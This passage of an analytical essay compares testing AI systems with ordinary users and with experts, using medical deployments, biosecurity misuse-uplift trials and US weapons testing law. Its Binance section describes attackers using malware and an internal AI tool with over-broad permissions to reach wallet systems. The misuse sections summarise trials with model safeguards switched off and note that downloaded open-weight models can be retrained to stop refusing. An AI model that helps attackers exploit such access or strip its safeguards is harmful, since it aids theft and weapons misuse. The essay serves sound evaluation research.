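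*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, reported that the model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. A model this accurate can still give disappointing results in a clinic if it rejects many photographs. Suppose a system rejects 21% of photographs and reads 95% of the rest correctly. A laboratory test that used only good photographs would report 95% accuracy, but out of 100 patients in the clinic, 79 would get a reading and about 75 would get a correct one.

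Rejecting blurred photographs is a sensible precaution, since the blur might hide disease. But patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses were annoyed when a rejected photograph showed no disease that they could see, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. A lower standard for image quality would have given more patients a result that day, but it would also have increased the number who got a wrong result. Choosing the standard well requires knowing what happens to patients whose photographs are rejected, which varies from clinic to clinic.

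The system also had to send each image over the internet. At one clinic where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, a nurse said that staff had screened only ten people in the first two hours. This is one nurse's recollection of a bad morning, and cameras and connections have probably improved since 2020. The rejection rate is also dated, but conditions in the room where staff take the photographs still affect any system that relies on them.

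### Alerts in a busy clinic

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has an assistant called AI Consult inside its electronic patient records. Its users are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when they clicked a button. Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

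The second version checks the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda gave this version to a random half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors checked the records of 5,666 of these visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it.

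| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

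Penda trained the clinicians before they started, but at first many took little notice of the alerts. In 35–40% of visits, at least one red alert was still unresolved at the end. The share was about the same among clinicians without access to the tool, which ran in the background without showing them its alerts. Penda then showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, coached them, and appointed a skilled user at each clinic to help the others. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

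Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that this campaign worked, but other things had changed. During the first month, Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and discovered that the advice often came too late to use. The tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, a problem nobody had seen in testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the alerts to leave out tests the clinics could not do. The clinicians had a month's practice by then as well, so it is unclear from the study how much of the later gain came from coaching.

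Better care also took longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those rates, a clinician working without a break would see 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6, and patients would wait longer.

The panel of doctors judged records rather than patients' health, and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and helped to analyse it. A later randomised trial of the tool, led by researchers outside Penda, is therefore an important check. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed patients for 14 days, and treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but chance could explain that, as the plausible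 range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

The trial did confirm that clinicians with the tool kept better records and chose more appropriate treatments, according to an expert panel. It began in the same chain of clinics four days after the first study ended, so some of the control group may already have learned from the tool, which would hide part of its effect. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may not always slow clinicians down much.

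The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases. A test of the advice alone would have produced the 92% figure without showing how clinicians responded to the advice.

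### A screening programme in Sweden

In a breast-screening programme, the ordinary operators are radiologists, though they know far more medicine than most users of medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas.

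Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, and radiologists had fewer mammograms to read with AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. That difference could be due to chance, so on this measure the trial shows only that AI did no worse.

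The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence here that ordinary staff can run an AI system well. Dratsch and colleagues found in an experiment that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists, but the trial measured the whole screening programme, including any such mistakes, and still found more cancers. The staff were specialists doing a task they already knew. The software had a limited job within an existing routine, and nobody had to work out what to ask it.

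### Keeping it in tune

Each study of an AI system tests a particular version. The Swedish programme used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). These results were published more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A hospital that buys the product after reading them may get a different version and have to decide whether the evidence still applies. Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

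A new version can cause trouble even if its answers are better. Penda's tool makes more than 8,000 checks a day, so if a new model marked one more check in a hundred red, clinicians would get about 80 extra pop-ups a day. Penda found that clinicians may start ignoring alerts when there are too many. Penda could test a new model in the background first, as it did for the clinicians without the tool, and count the alerts before anyone saw them.

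The best model in a laboratory may also be the wrong one for a clinic. Penda recognised that models that reason at length before answering handle difficult health questions better, but it preferred GPT-4o because the slower models' advice would have come too late to affect the visit. A test that scored only answer quality would probably have favoured a slower model.

Some faults come from the software around the model. In an early version of AI Consult, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the section the clinician was still writing. The unfinished section could then produce another red alert, and so on. Penda's testers caught this before launch. During the later trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. Staff found the error quickly, and it affected 45 consultations.

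Penda had its own IT and clinical quality teams and a software supplier willing to change the code. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Penda was a particularly strong setting for such a project. A small practice using the same model would have to rely on somebody else to notice these problems.

### Access at Binance

Giving people access they shouldn't have did little harm in a clinical trial, but it is much more dangerous at a company that stores other people's money. On 29 October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to reach the systems that controlled its wallets and took about $6.3 billion.

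According to Binance's incident report, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the theft took five months to prepare. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed the malware and replaced his computer and login details, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a post at a company that didn't exist. The last stage was a coding test that also contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments.

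This is the company's own preliminary account. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, mentioned only one engineer's laptop, and the account grew considerably over the next four days. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) noted that investigation and independent review were continuing. The incident report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself, and it is unclear whether the attackers could have succeeded without the tool.

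Commentators quickly went further. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees for "vibe coding", or having an AI write software without checking it closely. Constantin's summary describes two malicious downloads and the misuse of an internal tool, but does not mention AI-written code. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* made the narrower claim that the company's own AI tools had become part of the attack.

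Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said the company had loosened some staff permissions during its push to adopt AI that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she linked the theft to overly broad access granted during the introduction of AI tools, but adds that the final technical cause was still unknown. He Yi is better placed to know than an outside commentator, but her explanation remains unconfirmed.

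If she is right, the fault lay in maintenance. An AI tool is more useful when it can reach more files and systems, so staff have a reason to widen its access but rarely as strong a reason to narrow it again. Anyone who takes over an employee's computer may then be able to use everything the tool can reach.

### Stopping, undoing and doing without

The damage from a fault that goes on causing harm is roughly

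*v*(*n* + *s*) − *r*,

where *v* is the harm done per hour, *n* the hours until somebody notices, *s* the further hours until they stop it, and *r* the harm they can undo. Unauthorised withdrawals from Binance continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). That is about $1.6 billion an hour. An hour's quicker response would have saved that much if the thieves had taken the money at an even rate, but they emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes, so no human response could have saved everything.

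By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, though the frozen money still had to be returned. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance also rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Binance had suspended withdrawals straight after the theft. *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they resumed four weeks later, on 26 November, with a few networks still interrupted.

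In the first month of the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The reviewers thought that following this advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, so the case would count as a success in a test of the model alone. But at that stage the alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

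A blank screen can mean that the system has found no problem or that it isn't working. Penda added its green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would arrive, but the tick also removes some of that doubt by confirming that the check has run.

Staff also need a way to work without the system, and this becomes harder as the organisation uses the system to save labour. A hypothetical screening programme with 1,000 mammograms a week needs 2,000 readings if each one is read twice. If AI sends 90% of them to a single radiologist, the programme needs only 1,100 readings and may gradually cut its staff to match. If the software then fails, the remaining radiologists can double-read only 550 mammograms a week. The other 450 must wait or be read by one radiologist without AI. The Thai clinics, by contrast, could go back to emailing photographs to a specialist.

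### What experts could have found

A good expert-run test could have revealed more of these problems than Watson-Watt's argument might suggest.

| Problem | Could an expert-run test have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| Photographs taken in poor light | Yes, with photographs from ordinary clinics |
| Slow connections and too many users at once | Yes, with a slow line and simulated users |
| A loop of red alerts | Yes, and Penda's testers found it |
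| A route from one engineer's computer to the wallets | Probably, if security testers had started from such a computer on the live network |
| Permissions that staff had loosened | Only by inspecting the live system |
| Clinicians who ignored correct alerts | No |
| Patients who could not easily come back another day | No |

Most of the "yes" answers rely on hindsight. Google's engineers could easily have tested the system on dim photographs, but they first had to learn how dim the clinics were. Once a field study finds such a condition, a laboratory can reproduce it with little effort for every later model, so one visit to the clinics can improve many expert-run tests.

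The last two problems, unlike the others, depend on people's habits and circumstances. An expert testing an alert will read it, but ordinary staff may not. Some of Penda's clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left, so the patient could already have gone to collect the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda had to persuade those clinicians to change the order of their work. Testers could have imagined this problem, but they couldn't have worked out how common it was.

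Experts can check an AI system's permissions, but they have to do it in the workplace and keep coming back, because staff may have given the live system permissions that the test copy lacks. Binance plans to bring in three outside security companies for audits. It has also tested its ordinary staff with simulated phishing and similar tricks, and InternetUA reports that seven employees failed. Each received a serious warning that they could lose their job if they failed again. The warnings may make them more careful, but may also make the next person who downloads something suspicious slower to report it.

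## Should dangerous capabilities be tested with novices or with experts?

The thieves who robbed Binance were very different from the staff the company had built its AI tool for. They prepared for five months and needed to succeed only once. A trial in which ordinary employees got little out of the tool would have been no evidence that such thieves could do little with it.

Misuse reverses Watson-Watt's argument, because a system that fails in ordinary hands is a poor product but may still help a skilled attacker. Evaluators also cannot draw a fair sample of future attackers, as an insurer can of its clerks, because attackers choose themselves. They probably include a larger share of stubborn people and people with relevant skills than the public does.

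Most published misuse trials concern biology, and the larger ones mostly test novices. They measure how much AI helps people compared with the internet alone, rather than the operator gap.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to both medicine and weapons. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one long computing task, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models from early and mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

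AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.) Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had worked without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while the experts scored 22.2%.

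The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices with more time may have had an advantage. None of the experts used AI. The study shows that a novice with AI can outperform an expert without it, but a real expert attacker would presumably have AI too.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. As in the Oxford medical trial, people missed much of the help the system could have given them. Most of the AI users (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, which novices are badly placed to do, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. An attacker who learned to copy the models' answers might therefore gain more than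 these participants did.

The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found full questions from the exam online, which may have helped them.

AI produced no uplift in one of the long virology tasks, where participants scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the scientific paper the task depended on, so nobody needed AI to find it. A trial can detect less uplift when the comparison group already has more of what it needs.

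The models had their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which came from AI models reading the participants' comments. Someone who didn't mention a refusal may never have asked for anything the safeguards were meant to block.

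### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who has the right answer may still fail to get a result in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices succeed at laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience worked in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

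Five tasks together stood in for the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

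The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), which is no evidence of a difference. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

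Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The same statistical model estimated that AI made the whole sequence of three core tasks only 1.32 times as likely to succeed. If each task became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the tasks were independent, the sequence would become almost three times as likely. AI did not help with every task, and a slightly smaller share of people finished the DNA assembly task with AI than without it.

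The trial made very large gains from AI unlikely for people like these with models like those, but AI may still have helped. Completion rates were much lower than the team had planned for (18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it) or outside forecasters had predicted (12% and 27%). At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

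### Why the two trials disagree

The two studies used models of about the same age, but one found a large uplift and the other a small and uncertain one. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. In partial support of this, both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a careful hand movement looks like.

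Yet the pattern of successes doesn't fit this explanation well. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to do it. The DNA-assembly task proved much harder. It required participants to work out from written sequences which pieces and materials they needed, and the models often got this wrong. AI users placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

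Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. This makes the laboratory result less reassuring, because a developer can correct bad advice in the next model, whereas a lack of hands-on skill would have remained a barrier for longer.

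Users contributed to the problem too. Like the Oxford participants, novices at the bench had to give the AI the relevant facts, which benchmark questions already contain. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of failing cells might have helped. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so heavier use might not have closed the gap.

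A written test gives credit for each right answer, but one mistake in the laboratory can ruin weeks of work. An AI system can therefore raise people's test scores a lot while barely increasing the number of projects they finish.

Earlier hands-on studies were too small or too short to settle much of this. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience attempted a basic procedure with either a reasoning model or the internet alone.

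### Plans for four kinds of weapon

In some studies, people plan an attack and experts judge the plan. RAND ran an early one with 15 teams and models from summer 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without AI (*p* = 0.64).

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts and tested a model that had not yet been released. They set a maximum level of education for each kind of weapon, and a minimum for every kind except nuclear. In biology, for instance, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

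One group planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another planned only with the internet, and a third used the model from the start. Technical specialists and experts on terrorism then scored each plan without knowing which tools its author had used. The design separates the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one, and in at least one domain the two effects went in opposite directions.

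Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance to count uplift as material if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by at least a tenth of its scale and by more than chance could explain. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types.

The experts also rated the model's instruction directly. Depending on the domain, they judged between 19% and 69% of it to be at least as good as an expert's. A study of the model's output alone would have caused concern in all four domains, although the people using it produced materially better plans in only one.

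The rule for deciding which results count may have been too strict. Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many measures at once. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misuse studies should use a more lenient standard, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than worrying about a harmless one. They recommend reporting results both with and without the correction. In the chemical domain, one measure of practical planning came close to the threshold and might have met a looser one.

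Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions of what would have happened. Amazon added safeguards in response to the findings, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Biologists who are not weapons experts

Many people are neither novices nor weapons experts. A biologist with a doctorate knows how to run an experiment but may know little about a particular organism. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps.

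For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates but no weapons or defence background, using a version of the model without safeguards. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
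|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the average was well above the 1.8 failures that Anthropic had set as its mark for a notable result. An earlier trial with the older Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, better than the newer Opus 4.6, so groups this small don't give a reliable ranking of models. (The conditions differed slightly too.)

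In the last row of the table, the model did about as well by itself as with a biologist. If this holds more widely, expertise in biology may add little to writing a protocol, and a less qualified attacker might get one just as good. The trial didn't test this because it included no novices, and the protocol would still have been far from a finished experiment.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used some non-expert red-teamers. Its STEM Fellows, who have scientific training, received instructions similar to those given to the weapons and biosecurity experts. The experts rated the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible, whereas the fellows' plans were judged only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. This is the closest the misuse evidence comes to showing an operator gap, but the comparison wasn't controlled,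 and the experts may have made good plans because they already knew how.

### Three views on whom to test

The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Very few people can cause a biological catastrophe today, and a system that made everyone else even slightly more capable could add more danger than one that helped those few. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that novices may be closer to success than most people assume. The SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The number of people who taught themselves to grow cells in the laboratory trial gives this some support, but that was only one of several tasks, and very few participants finished the core sequence.

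Others would test experts because experts are closest to succeeding. An expert may lack only one piece of knowledge, and can recognise it when the model supplies it. Real use also provides some evidence for testing experts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biology research that Anthropic found on Claude, all involving scientists. We can't tell from these cases who most attackers are, because scientists ask detailed biology questions for ordinary reasons, which makes a monitoring system more likely to flag them, and novices may be asking elsewhere.

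Experts can also play two different roles in a test. They can try to find the most that a model can do, which requires strong elicitation, or they can stand in for expert attackers to measure how much the model adds to what those attackers could already do. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A model that perfectly explains what every specialist knows gives specialists almost no uplift, but it might help a novice a great deal. A lack of expert uplift is therefore no reason to skip tests with novices.

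A more precise approach is to describe the attacker first and then choose testers to match. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who led the computer-based study) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes affect the details of a test. For example, whether one correct result in five attempts, or one in a hundred, should count as a success depends on how many attempts the attacker could make.

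Most developers haven't been so specific. In April 2026, Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other policies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers at all. A developer that hasn't specified the attacker can later choose testers who are likely to produce the result it wants.

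Anthropic describes the attackers each threshold covers. The higher one is for well-resourced teams developing new weapons, and the lower one is for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it passes the lower threshold, but says it's difficult to be fully confident whether it does, and a trial with experts could not settle the question.

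Matching testers to attackers is the best of the three approaches, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which group is most dangerous. But it requires several trials instead of one, and developers will have to choose which ones to prioritize.

### Adding up the harm

For each group of attackers, let *n* be the number who try, *p*₀ their chance of success without AI and *p*₁ their chance with it. If every success does the same damage, the expected added harm is

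Σ *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. In this invented example there are two:

| Group | Number who try | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.9 |

The calculation is 10 × 0.10 = 1 for the experts and 10,000 × 0.00019 = 1.9 for the novices. The novices account for almost two-thirds of the added harm, even though each still has only one chance in 5,000.

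The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If only 1,000 novices tried, they would add 0.19 successes, fewer than the experts would add. With about 5,260 novices, the two groups would add the same number. If an expert's attack did ten times as much damage as a novice's, the experts would account for most of the added harm even with 10,000 novices. People may disagree about whom to test because they make different assumptions about how many people would try.

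AI could also change the number of novices who try. If easier access to help led another 5,000 to try, each with a 0.02% chance of success, expected successes among novices would rise from 0.1 to 3, an increase of 2.9 rather than 1.9. A trial that assigns people a task can't measure this effect, because its participants didn't decide to attempt an attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure harmful uplift as a ratio, here *p*₁/*p*₀, which is 20 for the novices and 1.5 for the experts. A ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't depend on how many novices there are. It also becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that AI has created a new ability. In a small trial, this can happen by luck. Suppose AI makes no difference and everyone has a 2% chance of success. In a trial with 76 people without AI and 77 with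 it, there is about a 17% chance that nobody in the first group succeeds and somebody in the second does.

A large increase for one group may also produce a much smaller increase in the total. In the example, the expected number of successes across both groups is 2.1 without AI. If AI helped only the novices, their chances would rise twentyfold, but the total would rise to 4, less than double. Forecasters seem to reason similarly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

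The novices' chances in the table are far too small to measure directly. A group of 77 novices with a 0.02% chance each would produce about 0.015 successes on average. The average could also hide a dangerous minority. If 100 of the 10,000 novices were unusually gifted and had a 2% chance each, while the rest had none, the average would still be 0.02%. A random sample of 77 would include none of the gifted novices about 46% of the time. Researchers therefore have to use easier tasks as stand-ins for the real one, and look at the best participants as well as the average.

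### What volunteers can't reproduce

Trials can't recruit attackers, so they use people who are available. In the laboratory trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and everyone had to be free for half of every weekday for eight weeks. Experts are harder to find, and trials with them tend to be small. Anthropic's, for example, used groups of six to twelve biologists. METR warns in its post that studies of expert teams will also need ways to measure success in research that nobody has done before, and closer oversight, because the work itself could be dangerous.

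Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. The laboratory participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. A determined attacker might work harder and keep going for years, so trials may understate the danger. But attackers also have to obtain materials, hide what they are doing and work without a professional laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody in their trial had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It is not clear whether trials understate or overstate the danger overall.

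Time limits have a similar effect. The planning study gave people one or two days, Anthropic gave them 16 hours, and the laboratory trial gave them at most 156 hours. When the laboratory trial ended, people with AI were further along in most of the steps. With a few more months, some might have finished, but they might equally have stayed stuck on the same problem.

Researchers can run a trial with safeguards on or off, depending on what they want to know. A trial with safeguards off measures what the model could contribute if someone got around them, while one with safeguards on measures the help available from the product as sold. The most informative results are uplift with safeguards on and no uplift with them off. Zhang and colleagues found uplift with safeguards on in written tasks. The laboratory trial came close to showing no uplift with safeguards off, but too few people finished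 for it to rule out a moderate effect. If a trial with safeguards on finds no uplift, the developer still needs to know whether the model is incapable or the safeguards are working.

Finally, the models are often out of date by the time the results appear. According to METR's post, developers launched four new leading models during the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. The post proposes running a trial about every six months, with quick automated tests of each new model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would be much faster, but few trials exist to learn from, and the laboratory result shows that benchmark scores can be badly misleading.

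A trial every six months also assumes that a developer can tighten the safeguards if the next one has worrying results. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't do this after release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes the model as released, but a skilled user can retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing and then pass it on to people who couldn't have retrained it themselves. Developers of such models therefore have to run the tests with safeguards off before release, and they should include novices as well as experts.

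## Where does the law already require tests with ordinary operators?

AI developers mostly choose who operates a model in a test. Makers of weapons and medical devices have less freedom, because US law and regulators call for tests with the kind of people who will use the product. Aviation rules limit how much skill an aircraft may require. Under European AI law, providers should consider their users but don't have to run a trial with them.

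### Weapons and "typical military users"

Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Both the conditions and the users must be representative, so even a realistic exercise would not meet this definition if the manufacturer's best engineer operated the equipment.

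The same statute creates a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is usually called DOT&E. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take findings to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not run it. Congress wanted this separation to protect soldiers from overoptimistic developers. Vannevar Bush had wanted a similar one during World War II, but to protect his scientists from the military.

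A major weapons programme can't go beyond a low initial rate of production until it has completed its first operational test, according to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. Problems should therefore be found before the government has bought most of the weapons. Under the U.S. Code, the contractor's employees may not help to conduct the operational test of a major programme, except for those whom the military plans to use to operate, maintain or support the system in combat.

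DOT&E's guidance, *Realistic Operational Conditions*, calls for "typical operators and maintainers", the expected wartime pace, and equipment representative of what the factory will produce. It also calls for a realistic threat and cybersecurity testing, so typical soldiers and a capable enemy belong in the same test. AI evaluators usually study ordinary users and skilled attackers separately. If Binance's internal tool had been tested the military way, ordinary engineers would have done their usual work while professional attackers tried to trick them.

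### The cuts of 2025

Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said that redundant and non-statutory work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the reorganization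 would save more than $300 million a year.

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee tests. The officers who remained there said they had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

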